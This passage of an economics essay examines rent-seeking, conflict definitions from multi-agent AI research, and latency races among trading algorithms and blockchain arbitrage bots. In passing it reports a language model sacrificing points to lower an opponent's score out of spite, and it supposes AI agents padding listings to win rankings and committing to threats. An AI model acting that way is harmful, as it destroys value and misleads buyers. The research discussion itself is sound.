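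With ten rivals, the research as a whole is still worth more than the effort put into it, but the last unit of effort adds only about 0.53 to the total. The researcher who contributes that unit receives 1, of which 0.47 comes out of the other researchers' shares. An hour of work can therefore be partly production and partly appropriation, and the proportions depend on how many others are doing the same work.

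Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find a similar inefficiency in how researchers choose what to work on. In a competitive market, too many resources go to the most rewarding problems, which researchers therefore tackle too soon. The loss is so large that all the research together is worth only as much as if every resource had gone to the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

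Whether a patent race is wasteful depends partly on how badly people need the invention. In the earlier example without discounting, two firms spend 50 in total and make the discovery after two years on average. Ten firms spend 90 and make it after 1.1 years. The additional 40 brings the discovery forward by a little less than a year, so it is worthwhile only if users value having the invention a year earlier at more than 45. A vaccine during an epidemic would easily meet this condition, but a slightly thinner phone might not.

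A research tournament gives the public better designs rather than earlier ones. If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best of 50 attempts scores 98.0 on average and the best of 90 scores 98.9, so the 40 extra attempts add less than one point. They would add more if a few rare designs were far better than the rest.

Rivals can also do too little research. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes opposing forces that can make the amount of research too high or too low. A firm deciding how much to spend ignores the loss it causes rivals by overtaking them, which encourages too much research. It also ignores benefits it cannot charge for, such as ideas that others build on, which encourages too little.

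Real races often combine research with legal manoeuvring. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, and Bell's lawyers argued that his had arrived first. The experiments brought the telephone closer, but the argument over who filed first affected only who would own it. The two kinds of effort are hard to separate completely, because a firm that expects its lawyers to win a broader patent also has more reason to do research.

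### Candidates, sellers and their AI agents

Frankel and Kartik also find a simple formula for the share of their potential gains that job candidates waste on collecting qualifications:

β / (β + σ)

Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when employers believe a candidate is 1 percent more able, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given qualification falls when the candidate really is 1 percent more able. Candidates waste half of what they could have gained if both are 1, but only a quarter if σ is 3 and β is still 1, because weaker candidates then find it harder to imitate stronger ones. The formula holds when both percentages are the same at all levels of ability. Harder exams do not change the share wasted, because candidates respond by aiming for lower marks.

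This calculation leaves out what employers do with the information. If they know who is most able, they can give the best equipment or training to the people who will use it best. Frankel and Kartik compare a labour market where qualifications reveal ability with one where nobody signals and employers treat all candidates alike. Signalling is better overall when abilities differ widely, or when qualifications are much easier for able people to obtain. Otherwise, the resources candidates put into qualifications can exceed the benefit of better investments. Some education also teaches people something useful, which adds to the benefit.

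Suppose two shops' AI agents compete on an online marketplace for a sale that would earn either shop 100, and better-ranked offers are more likely to win. Each agent spends 25 on computation. If the agents use it to find cheaper suppliers and faster delivery, and pass on some of the benefit, buyers gain. If they use it to fill their listings with popular search terms, buyers get the same products and may find it harder to choose between them. Processor time and revenue could be identical in both cases, so an operator would have to examine what buyers received to tell the cases apart.

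Some of the agents' work would be harder to classify. A clearer product description raises an offer's rank and also helps buyers avoid purchases they would regret. If the marketplace sells the top position, the fee is a transfer, but the computation the agents use to choose their bids is a cost.

A buyer can also design a contest so that the rivals' effort includes the work the buyer wants done. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) studies how blockchain networks could buy computing work from many independent suppliers, such as owners of graphics chips who are paid to run AI models for a network's users. Giving all the work to the lowest-cost supplier would be cheapest, but the service would then depend on one company, which could fail or start charging monopoly prices.

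In one version of a Tullock contest, several suppliers each do part of the work. A larger total reward divides the work more evenly, but it also raises the cost of production because less efficient suppliers do more of the work. The extra expense is waste if the buyer cares only about cost, but it is useful if the buyer wants the service to survive the loss of a supplier.

### Profit-seeking and rent-seeking

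The economist James Buchanan distinguished useful rivalry from wasteful rivalry by the institutions around it. In his 1980 essay *Rent Seeking and Profit Seeking* (reprinted as Buchanan 2008), he argued that rent-seeking has always existed, but became more important because institutions changed and opened up opportunities that people in the nineteenth century did not have.

An entrepreneur who notices that people want something and supplies it earns a profit, which attracts imitators. As they enter, the price falls and the profit shrinks. Buchanan called this "a dynamic process of continuous resource reallocation" and credited it with economic growth. If a government limits the number of sellers, the same desire for profit leads people to compete for permission to sell. New competitors then increase the total spent on seeking permission without increasing the supply.

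In an essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan says that markets produce tolerably efficient results when laws protect property and enforce contracts. His claim depends on those laws. In Hirshleifer's model, nobody's output is secure, and ambitious people put much of their effort into taking what others make, even though there is no government to lobby.

Buchanan himself later widened the idea, arguing in a 1983 paper that rent-seeking can arise wherever people transfer something valuable without payment, including through gifts and bequests. Two brothers who visit a rich aunt every weekend hoping for an inheritance would be rent seekers in this sense, although the aunt may enjoy the visits.

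### Can an outsider identify waste?

Some economists who shared many of Buchanan's political views criticised his distinction. Pasour argues in *Rent Seeking* that nobody can identify rent-seeking waste objectively, and that observers who claim to have found it have substituted their own values for those of the people they are observing.

In one argument, Pasour questions the standard of comparison used to identify waste. A firm that introduces a new product can charge a high price because nobody else sells it. Conventional analysis finds a loss by comparing this with a market full of competing sellers. But for the time being, the alternative is that the product doesn't exist, so the firm's profit and its customers' benefit are both gains. Similarly, when the economists Cowling and Mueller counted "excessive" advertising and product differentiation among the costs of monopoly, they needed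 a standard for how much would have been enough.

Pasour also argues that costs are subjective. The cost of an hour is whatever the person expected to get from the best alternative use of it, which others cannot observe. An economist who subtracts one person's loss from another's gain also assumes that the two are comparable.

Pasour's other examples are political. Teachers who lobby for public schools are wasting resources if the state has no proper role in education, but not necessarily if it does. Orange growers lobby to keep rules that limit how much fruit reaches the market. Some economists defend such rules as stabilising agriculture, while others see them as raising growers' incomes. Jagdish Bhagwati had pointed out that lobbying for free trade can be worthwhile if the gains from trade exceed the resources used in lobbying. Tullock had suggested identifying harmful redistribution by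 its motives, but Pasour replies that a minimum wage has the same effects whatever its supporters wanted, and that most supporters have mixed motives.

Pasour considers a definition close to conflict as appropriation, from the American writer Albert Jay Nock, who contrasted producing and exchanging wealth with the "uncompensated appropriation of wealth produced by others". Pasour objects that police officers who lobby for a larger budget are trying to obtain other people's money, but the spending need not be wasteful if maintaining order is a proper job for the state.

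One answer to Pasour relies on the contestants' own preferences. Two equal lobbyists would both rather toss a coin than compete, and would sign an enforceable agreement to do so if they could. If nobody else objects, we can conclude that they are wasting effort without comparing one lobbyist's happiness with the other's. But if the rivals are producers, their customers will object to a truce. Employers may object if job candidates stop taking exams, and patients will object if drug companies agree to slow their research.

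Pasour accepts that rent-seeking waste exists and treats it as a growing problem, even though he thinks economists cannot measure it. He therefore needs an account of what it means for such waste to exist, and the standard of agreement among everyone affected would at least provide one.

An observer who can't tell what the rivals intend can still ask what would change if they all doubled their effort. If two lobbyists do so, their chances stay the same and only their spending rises. If two producers do so in the market described above, the price halves and customers get twice as much for their money. The answer depends on what the effort does, regardless of motive. The test can't classify every case, since doubling all the legal work in a lawsuit might produce both more evidence and more obstruction.

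By either standard, the police officers' lobbying can be appropriation even if the police are worth what they cost. The hours they spend persuading politicians are not spent on policing, although the budget they win may pay for more of it. Pasour's objection is harder to answer when outsiders disagree about the result. If teachers stopped lobbying for schools, some parents would object and some taxpayers would be pleased. An observer could count the hours the teachers spent lobbying, but would have to judge the value of public education to say whether those hours were wasted.

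## Where does this definition disagree with defining conflict as avoidable loss?

Researchers who study conflict among AI systems usually define it as an outcome that leaves the parties worse off than they had to be. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word for any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. An outcome is off the frontier if another possible outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also the exhaustion of a common resource by its users. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that others often use the word more narrowly.

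*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines an outcome as costly conflict if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer, which is slightly stricter than Hammond's definition. Suppose A and B get 50 each when they could have had 50 and 60. Hammond's definition counts this as conflict because B could gain without A losing anything, but Clifton's doesn't because A has no reason to prefer the change. Economists call an outcome weakly Pareto efficient if it isn't conflict by Clifton's definition, and *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes this as the mildest efficiency requirement anyone can impose. The two definitions agree if B can give A one of the ten extra units, because both would then prefer the change.

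Conflict could also mean one agent giving something up to harm another, either for the sake of the harm or to gain something by it. Experimenters measure this with money-burning games. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 40 pence of their own to cut other people's bonuses, and knew that nobody would gain from it. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), a language model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, and treats it as a cause of conflict rather than conflict itself. Someone who mainly fears cruelty might still prefer to measure the harm directly.

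### Where the definitions agree

When two equal rivals each spend 25 on a lottery contest for a prize of 100, appropriation totals 50 units. Both would prefer an even split with no spending, so the outcome is also conflict by Hammond's definition and by Clifton's. Each rival also spends to reduce the other's chance of winning, which is costly harm.

Clifton and colleagues judge outcomes after everyone knows who won. If one rival takes the whole prize, the winner ends with 75 and would not exchange that for 50. But both rivals would prefer the same result without any spending, since 100 and 0 is better for each of them than 75 and −25. The outcome therefore still counts as avoidable loss.

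In this contest, appropriation and avoidable loss both equal 50 units, because effort is the only thing lost and the rivals could have saved all of it. The two measures differ when the parties lose something besides effort or have no practical way to save the effort.

The two definitions can also differ if the comparison leaves out some of the people affected. Two firms that compete for customers would both earn more in a cartel, so their rivalry is inefficient if only the firms count. Hammond and colleagues avoid calling this rivalry conflict by first asking whether cooperation is desirable. They classify a cartel as collusion, a separate kind of failure. The appropriation definition also excludes the firms' rivalry, because their effort goes into making goods.

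### Five cases

The following cases assume that each agent cares only about its own material gain.

**Sabotage.** A and B have even chances of winning a contract worth 10. A spends 1 on wrecking B's machinery, which was worth 50, and wins. Appropriation is only 1, the amount A spent. The avoidable loss is 51, because A ends with 9 and B with −50, whereas A would have had 10 and B 0 if B had let A have the contract.

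**Failed coordination.** A and B prefer different data formats, and each must choose one. If they choose the same format, the agent that prefers it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If they choose different formats, both get nothing. Each insists on its favourite. Neither spent anything on taking from the other, but both would have gained if they had agreed on either format. Clifton and colleagues list miscoordination among the causes of costly conflict.

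If both formats were worth 50 to each agent, their goals would be identical, and Hammond and colleagues would call the failure miscoordination instead of conflict. They demonstrated miscoordination with two language models, one trained on American rules for yielding to emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

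**Free theft.** A moves 5 units out of B's account with a command that uses no resources, and B does not resist. Neither agent spends anything on appropriation. Every outcome that is better for B is worse for A, so the theft leaves them on the Pareto frontier. None of the definitions counts this as conflict, although most people would say that A has wronged B. A harm definition would include it only if it dropped the condition that the agent doing the harm must give something up to do it. The theft would count as avoidable loss if the goods were worth more to B than to A, as with medicine that only B needs, because B could then buy them back at a price that leaves both better off.

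If B spends 3 on locks and this deters A from stealing, appropriation is 3, although neither harms the other. B would have 3 more if it could rely on A to stay away without locks, and A would lose nothing, so this is conflict by Hammond's definition. Clifton's definition requires that A gain too, as it would if B paid A 1 for a promise not to steal.

In an armed peace, two agents each start with 100 units, spend 37.5 on arms, produce with the rest, and divide the output without fighting. Appropriation takes 75 of their combined 200 units. Whether they could have avoided this loss depends on whether they could have disarmed.

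| Case | Appropriation | Off the Pareto frontier? | Would all prefer another outcome? | Costly harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed coordination | 0 | Yes, if goals differ | Yes | No |
| Free theft | 0 | No | No | No |
| Locks that work | 3 | Yes | Only if A shares the saving | No |
| Armed peace | 75 | If disarmament counts as possible | If disarmament counts as possible | No |

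Spite makes sabotage harder to classify. Suppose that there is no contract, and that A enjoys each unit B loses as much as a tenth of a unit of its own. If A spends 1 to wreck the machinery and B loses 50, the sabotage is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to A. If A's only alternative is to leave B alone, A prefers the sabotage, so it isn't costly conflict under Clifton's definition. But if B can pay A 10 to stay away, A gets 10 plus 1 from the pleasure of B's loss, and B loses 10 instead of 50. Both prefer the payment, so the sabotage is costly conflict. There is no such deal if A cares only about how much B loses. Clifton and colleagues call this pure spite and think it unlikely, but they point out that milder spite also makes conflict more likely by reducing the range of settlements that an agent prefers to fighting. The appropriation definition also has trouble with spite, because A was not trying to gain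 or keep a share of anything. On a strict reading, not even the 1 unit A spent counts as conflict.

Costly harm is a misleading measure when agents punish unfairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a participant sees one player divide 30 points with another. The participant can then spend up to 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. This is costly harm even if it teaches the divider to share fairly. Taylor says in *Measurement Research Agenda* that a test for excessive punishment in AI systems must distinguish it from deterrence and enforcing norms.

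### Why rivals settle but still arm

To explain armed peace, Garfinkel and Skaperdas add negotiation to the model in which agents fight over what they produce. Each agent first decides how much to spend on arms. The two then try to agree on how to divide their output. If either refuses, they fight, and the winner takes whatever survives.

The main reason to settle is that fighting destroys things. Suppose output is 100, the sides are evenly armed, and a war would destroy 40 percent of output. Each side can expect 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 30.

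Risk-averse agents may prefer a settlement even if war destroys nothing. If an agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its income, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth the same to it as a certain 25. A war over land can also leave the winner with more than its people can farm well and the loser with too little. Suppose each side has 100 workers, there are 100 units of land, and output is the square root of land times labour. If one side wins all the land, it produces 100 and the other produces nothing, an average of 50. If they split the land evenly, each produces about 71.

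But they still arm, because arms determine what each side would get from a war, and therefore the least it will accept in negotiations. Suppose the two agree to share equally whatever they save by not fighting. With 40 percent destruction, A's share of the output is then

0.6 × A's chance of winning a war + 0.2

If its rival were unarmed, A could still raise its income from 100 to about 159 with a single unit of arms, so both sides arm. With r = 1, each side stops at 37.5 units.

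| Outcome | Arms of each | Income of each |
|---|---|---|
| Open war | 50 | 30 |
| Settlement, divided by chances of winning | 50 | 50 |
| Settlement, savings shared equally | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Enforced disarmament | 0 | 100 |

The rule for dividing the output determines how much arms improve an agent's share. If the two divide output in proportion to their chances of winning, they spend as much on arms as they would before a war. If they share the savings equally, an extra percentage point in A's chance of winning raises A's share by only 0.6 points. Arms raise an agent's share even less when war is more destructive. If war would destroy 75 percent of output, each agent spends only 20 on arms and has an income of 80.

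Garfinkel and Skaperdas also report work by Anbarci and colleagues, who compared three bargaining rules and found that agents arm less under rules that give less weight to what each side would get from a war. They conclude that norms against making threats can raise incomes even where no authority enforces them.

### When a longer future favours war

In these examples, settling is better than fighting for both sides. Adding a second round can reverse this.

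Suppose two agents contest a prize of 100 today and another prize of 100 tomorrow. A war today would destroy 10 percent of both prizes and eliminate the loser. If they settle instead, each gets 50 today and 50 tomorrow but has to spend 22.5 on arms for tomorrow's negotiations, which leaves 77.5. If they fight, the winner gets 90 each day, or 180 in total, and never has to arm again, so an even chance of winning is worth 90. Both therefore prefer war. Today's arms don't affect the choice because both agents have already armed.

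If tomorrow mattered only a tenth as much to them as today, settling would be worth about 53 and fighting 49.5, so they would settle. In general, evenly matched agents prefer war when the fraction that survives it is more than

(1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λr/2)

where λ is the weight they give to tomorrow. With r = 1, they fight if war destroys less than 20 percent when λ is 1, but only if it destroys less than about 14 percent when λ is 0.5.

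Both are worse off because they cannot commit to peace. Each expects a war worth 180 to the winner, so each spends 45 on arms today and can expect a net gain of 45. If they could commit to settling on both days, each would spend 22.5 a day on arms and keep 55 over the two days. Total spending on arms is 90 in both cases, so the appropriation definition gives the same figure for the war as for the armed peace, although the war also destroys 20 units of the prizes.

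Arms can also make war more likely. *The Costs of Conflict* describes a model that McBride and Skaperdas developed and tested experimentally, in which the possibility of meeting again raises the likelihood of conflict. When both sides have invested more in arms, an armed peace takes more resources to maintain, so they are more likely to fight. In this model and others like it, the damage from a war does not depend on how heavily the sides have armed. If heavier arming made war more destructive, both sides could have more reason to settle.

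### Is a loss avoidable if nobody can enforce disarmament?

Two agents who each have an income of 62.5 under armed peace would both prefer to disarm and have 100. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that no authority is above the agents, so an agreement to disarm holds only if the agents can enforce it themselves. Ultimately they can do that only by threatening force, which requires arms.

Clifton and colleagues would still call this costly conflict, because they list the inability to commit to peace as one of its causes. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would sign a binding agreement to cooperate if they could. Hammond and colleagues seem to agree, because they count the depletion of a shared resource as conflict even though its users often can't enforce restraint. On this reading, a loss is avoidable if a better outcome is physically possible, whether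 or not the agents can reach it.

A narrower reading compares the outcome only with others that the agents could sustain. Armed peace might then not count as conflict, even if it takes more than a third of everyone's resources. Whether it counts would also depend on when the observer makes the comparison. Skaperdas (2006) notes in *Bargaining versus Fighting* that different amounts of spending on arms or litigation lead to different Pareto frontiers. Before arming, the agents could have 100 each. Once each has spent 37.5, they have only 125 to divide, so 62.5 each is on the frontier.

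Whether a loss counts as avoidable can depend heavily on which alternatives are considered. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) studies dilemmas between two agents who decide whether to explore. Situations in which both agents could do better are nearly universal under two of its definitions, but rare under the strict one, which requires the better outcome to be a stable equilibrium. In most of the strict dilemmas, one agent must accept a lower payoff to reach the outcome with the higher total. Missing that outcome is a loss to the group, but it isn't conflict under a definition that requires everyone to prefer the alternative.

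Disarmament sometimes needs no enforcer, for example when a small force achieves little. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) studies the choice between this kind of unarmed peace and open war.

AI systems may also be able to make agreements that people cannot. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton and colleagues also warn that better ways of making commitments could encourage agents to commit to threats. On the narrower reading, an armed peace would become conflict once such agreements were possible, even if the agents behaved exactly as before. The appropriation definition does not depend on which agreements are possible, because each side has spent 37.5 on arms whether or not a treaty was available.

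### Does adding destruction close the gap?

Avoidable loss is more useful to a mediator or someone designing negotiation rules, because it directs attention to outcomes the parties might accept. It also covers failures in which nobody tried to take anything. But applying it requires knowing what every party wants and what they could have achieved. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not single out the worst conflicts, so a small legal bill can qualify as well as a ruinous war. Costly harm is more useful for studying motives, since self-interest does not easily explain why someone would accept a loss to hurt another person and gain nothing. Applying the appropriation definition requires only a record of what agents spent and why, and it counts resources spent on arms that keep the peace.

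The appropriation definition leaves out destruction, so an act that takes few resources but does enormous damage barely counts as conflict. One remedy is to add the value of whatever the parties destroy while attacking or defending. The sabotage then counts as 51 instead of 1, which matches the avoidable loss. The two-day war counts as 110, compared with 90 for the armed peace. To cover spiteful sabotage, the extended definition would also have to include attacks that aim only to hurt. Weapons lost in battle should not count as destruction, because the measure already includes what the parties spent on them.

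This repairs the main gap, but the measure would still miss failed coordination, as well as production that people give up because they fear theft. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two agents who can either make butter together, which they would need arms to keep, or make margarine separately, which nobody can take. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, r is 1, and one unit of resources makes either one unit of butter or an amount of margarine worth 0.6 units of butter. If they make butter, each puts half of its resources into arms and ends up with 50. If they make margarine, each gets the equivalent of 60, so they choose margarine. They buy no arms and destroy nothing, so appropriation plus destruction is zero, although each could have had 100 with secure property.

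## What do trading algorithms racing for the same profit show?

Measuring conflict by its inputs requires a record of what each side spent, which most rivals keep private. Some automated markets come closer to providing one. Stock exchanges log every message a trading program sends, including those that arrive too late to succeed. On some blockchains, failed attempts also incur fees, and anyone can count these attempts on the shared ledger.

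### The race to a stale price

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares of an S&P 500 index fund at $100.01 each. Futures on the index then jump in Chicago, and the shares are now worth $100.05. Anyone who buys before the firm updates its offer gains four cents a share. Several rivals' algorithms send buy orders, while the firm's algorithm sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Economists call this a latency race, where latency is the delay between an event and the response to it.

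The four cents are a transfer from the firm to whoever snipes its offer. As with theft, the social cost is what the rivals spend to be first. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, list microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and sites on exchange rooftops among these expenses. The fastest message nearly always wins, so the race resembles an all-pay auction. In about 4 percent of the races they studied, small random delays inside the exchange let a slightly later message win.

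Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange for this spending. An exchange that handles orders one by one has to put one firm first, and that firm makes a profit, even if every firm has identical equipment and sees the news at the same instant. The prize therefore exists even when no firm has private information or better judgement.

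Competition does not remove the prize. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe these profits as looking like a constant. Faster equipment shortens how long a stale offer stays available, but it does not shrink the jump in the futures price. Firms that post offers expect to lose money to snipers, so they set slightly worse prices for everyone, and ordinary investors pay for the prize through those prices.

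### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data record completed trades and changes to the list of standing offers, but not failed attempts to buy or cancel. Researchers could therefore see the winner's trade or cancellation, but couldn't tell that others had raced against it. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the full message logs of the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, covering the 350 largest British companies. The logs contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a millionth of a second.

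The study counted an episode as a race if at least two participants acted at practically the same time on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one attempt had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The participants could all be trying to trade, or some could be trying to cancel orders. The study tested time windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

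Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner would have lost money if the shares were valued at the market price one second later.

These small sums add up to about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on the time window. The global figure assumes other markets resemble London's and leaves out currencies, bonds and futures.

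The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and nobody has measured how much of it the racers use up. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, point out that firms keep their spending on speed private. The six most active firms won 82 percent of the races in London. Six equal firms in a lottery contest would spend five sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. Real firms are unequal, which should reduce the waste, and some of their spending goes to exchange fees, which are partly transfers.

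### Bots that pay to fail

Arbitrage bots on blockchains compete for similar profits. If a large purchase raises the price of a token on one automated exchange, a bot can buy the token for less on another exchange and sell it on the first. The first bot to trade after the purchase gets the profit. Blockchains record transactions in batches called blocks.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) documented how bots on the Ethereum blockchain bid against each other for an early place in the block by offering higher transaction fees. The paper calls these contests priority gas auctions, after gas, the unit Ethereum uses to measure computation. The fees went to whoever assembled the block. Today, specialised auctions outside the blockchain filter out most losing bids before they reach it.

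The contest takes another form on Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, three faster and cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. On each, a single operator orders the transactions and hides pending ones. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares the bots to two people who want a rare book from a shop whose website updates only every ten minutes. One waits for the update and then makes a generous offer. The other keeps querying the shop's live inventory, which puts extra load on the shop's computers but may reveal the book sooner.

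A probing bot sends a small program that checks prices when the network runs it and trades only if it finds a profit. *Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models the contest as one in which an opportunity appears at a random moment, the players learn of it late, and the first action after that moment wins. A player who makes more frequent attempts leaves rivals shorter gaps in which to act first, so each player has a reason to send more, although most will find nothing.

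Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) examines one bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for every success. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from influencing the order of transactions. One of the bot's successful trades earned 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. Including failures, the bot used about 132 million units of gas per success, whereas a simple arbitrage trade can take as little as 200,000. Flashbots has a commercial interest in the problem because it designs auctions to replace this kind of competition, but others have found the same pattern.

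*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) gives the largest count. It reports nearly 1.4 billion transactions that changed nothing on the ledger except for the payment of fees, on three networks between September 2023 and July 2025. Some came from fraudsters or ordinary users whose trades failed. Bots looking for arbitrage profits, or for loans whose collateral they could buy at a discount, sent nearly three quarters of these transactions on Optimism and almost three fifths on Base.

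| Network | Share of all transactions that changed nothing | Bots' success rate | Bots in profit, ignoring failed attempts | Bots in profit, counting failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 2.6% | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| Optimism | 24% | 4.8% | 60% | 24% |
| Base | 37% | 2% | 82% | 28% |

After counting the fees for failed attempts, Pahari and colleagues found that bots that searched for arbitrage only by probing lost money as a group on both Optimism and Base. Their dissipation rate was slightly above 1. But bots that combined probing with calculations made in advance made a profit of about 1,437 ether (Ethereum's currency) from arbitrage on Base. Together, the bots spent less than the whole prize, and those with the better method kept most of what was left.

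The waste is the computation, and fees measure it imperfectly because they go to the network's operator. Flashbots reports that probing bots on Optimism used about 57 percent of the gas but paid about 9 percent of the fees. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger has to repeat the bots' work. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockspace Under Pressure* that several companies that index blockchain data announced they would end free access for Base because its high traffic had become too expensive to handle.

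### Charging more for each attempt

Wang and colleagues model the number of attempts that bots make if anyone can enter. Suppose that an opportunity worth 100 arises somewhere in a block, the network orders transactions at random, and each attempt costs c. If bots make S attempts, at least one of them comes after the opportunity with probability S/(S + 1). Bots keep entering until their expected winnings equal their fees:

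100 · S/(S + 1) = c · S, so S = 100/c − 1

If an attempt costs 1, bots make 99 attempts and pay 99 in fees. If it costs 2, they make 49 and pay 98. Doubling the fee halves the computation but hardly changes what the bots pay. Measured only in money, the dissipation rate is almost the same in both cases, although most of the payment is a transfer and the waste has fallen by half.

Base tested this idea when it introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and then raised it in steps. Wang and colleagues estimate that probing bots' share of gas fell from 27 percent to around 10 percent by the end of February 2026 and stayed mostly below 10 percent from March to June. The bots' gas use fell by 40 and 55 percent after the first two steps, respectively, while other use grew. The bots' use rose again after the next two steps, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities. These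 are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed, but the overall fall is large and in the direction the model predicts.

Adding capacity has the opposite effect. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its throughput from 15 million to about 26 million units of gas a second. Flashbots found that probing bots took almost all of the increase, and concluded that such bots have become the main limit on how far blockchains can grow. Wang and colleagues agree that bots take a disproportionate share of new capacity, but in their model that share levels off if demand from ordinary users grows too. In the months Flashbots studied, use by everyone else was roughly flat.

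### Can an exchange remove the prize or sell it?

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second, and execute all the trades in a batch at a single price. In the earlier example, several firms would bid for the shares offered at $100.01 and compete on price, pushing it towards $100.05. The firm that made the offer would therefore lose little even if it had no time to cancel. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen one time in 10,000.

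Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent. They derive this figure from the profits made in races, not from data on an exchange that adopted batch auctions. The figure does not include any reduction in what trading firms spend on speed.

Arbitrum instead sells a head start. Since 17 April 2025, its Timeboost system has auctioned an express lane one minute at a time. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. Bidders still compete for the same profit, but they now do so by offering payments to the organisation that governs the network.

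Capponi and Zhu model the old system as a Tullock contest in which traders send many copies of the same transaction. Each copy suffers a random delay, so a trader's chance of arriving first equals its share of all the copies sent. When the platform auctions a head start, the winner still sends copies, but the others send fewer because they are less likely to succeed. In the model, the total number of copies falls and the platform's revenue rises. The higher revenue matters politically because exchanges that sell fast connections may resist a reform that removes that income.

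To test the model, Capponi and Zhu counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other, from two months before the change to two months after it. On Arbitrum, these fell by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to four other networks. Estimates for Arbitrum alone imply a drop of 36 to 44 percent, though the 36 percent estimate, which controls for more outside influences, is statistically weak. Revenue from auctions and failed duplicates rose.

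*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) is less favourable, using data up to April 2026. The share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell only from 13.83 to 12.61 percent. Traffic also grew, so the paper's totals imply that failures rose from about 320,000 to 370,000 a day. In the express lane, 30 percent of transactions failed. Three companies won 99.74 percent of the auctions, and one of them, Kairos, resold access to other traders.

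Resale weakened the auction in two ways. The two largest bidders began buying access through Kairos instead of bidding against it, and the average price of a minute fell from $10–$30 to under $6. Resale also let several customers chase the same opportunity through the express lane. In one block that Messias and Torres examined, four of six Kairos transactions failed and paid Kairos nothing for their priority.

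The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Rapid duplicates may have fallen in the first two months while other failed attempts continued or moved into the express lane. Capponi and Zhu also use comparison networks, which makes their estimate of the auction's effect more convincing. However, their estimate covers only the period before resale came to dominate. The auction turned part of the prize into payments. Wintermute, one of the two largest bidders, earned about 2,267 ether from arbitrage before subtracting the 1,079 ether it paid for the lane.

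Ethereum has used auctions for longer, and its results are more encouraging because its bots succeed much more often. Pahari and colleagues found that only 17 percent of its bots' publicly broadcast transactions entered a block. The bots still had to prepare the rejected transactions, so the ledger now omits some of their effort.

### What do fast traders contribute?

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid. A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change from human to electronic trading clearly lowered trading costs and improved liquidity, although most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

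This defence covers the computers and staff needed to post offers, follow the news and keep prices consistent across markets. It is much weaker for the extra spending that decides which firm corrects a price 10 microseconds before the next, because investors gain almost nothing from such a small improvement.

Firms that post offers also buy speed to avoid being sniped, which may let them offer better prices as long as their rivals are fast. Like spending on locks, this still counts as appropriation, and the firms would need less of it if the exchange removed the prize. In London, the six most active firms did 80 percent of the taking in races but supplied only 42 percent of the offers taken. Firms posting offers lost money on average in races and made a modest profit on other trades, so the races discouraged firms from posting offers, the service that defenders praise.

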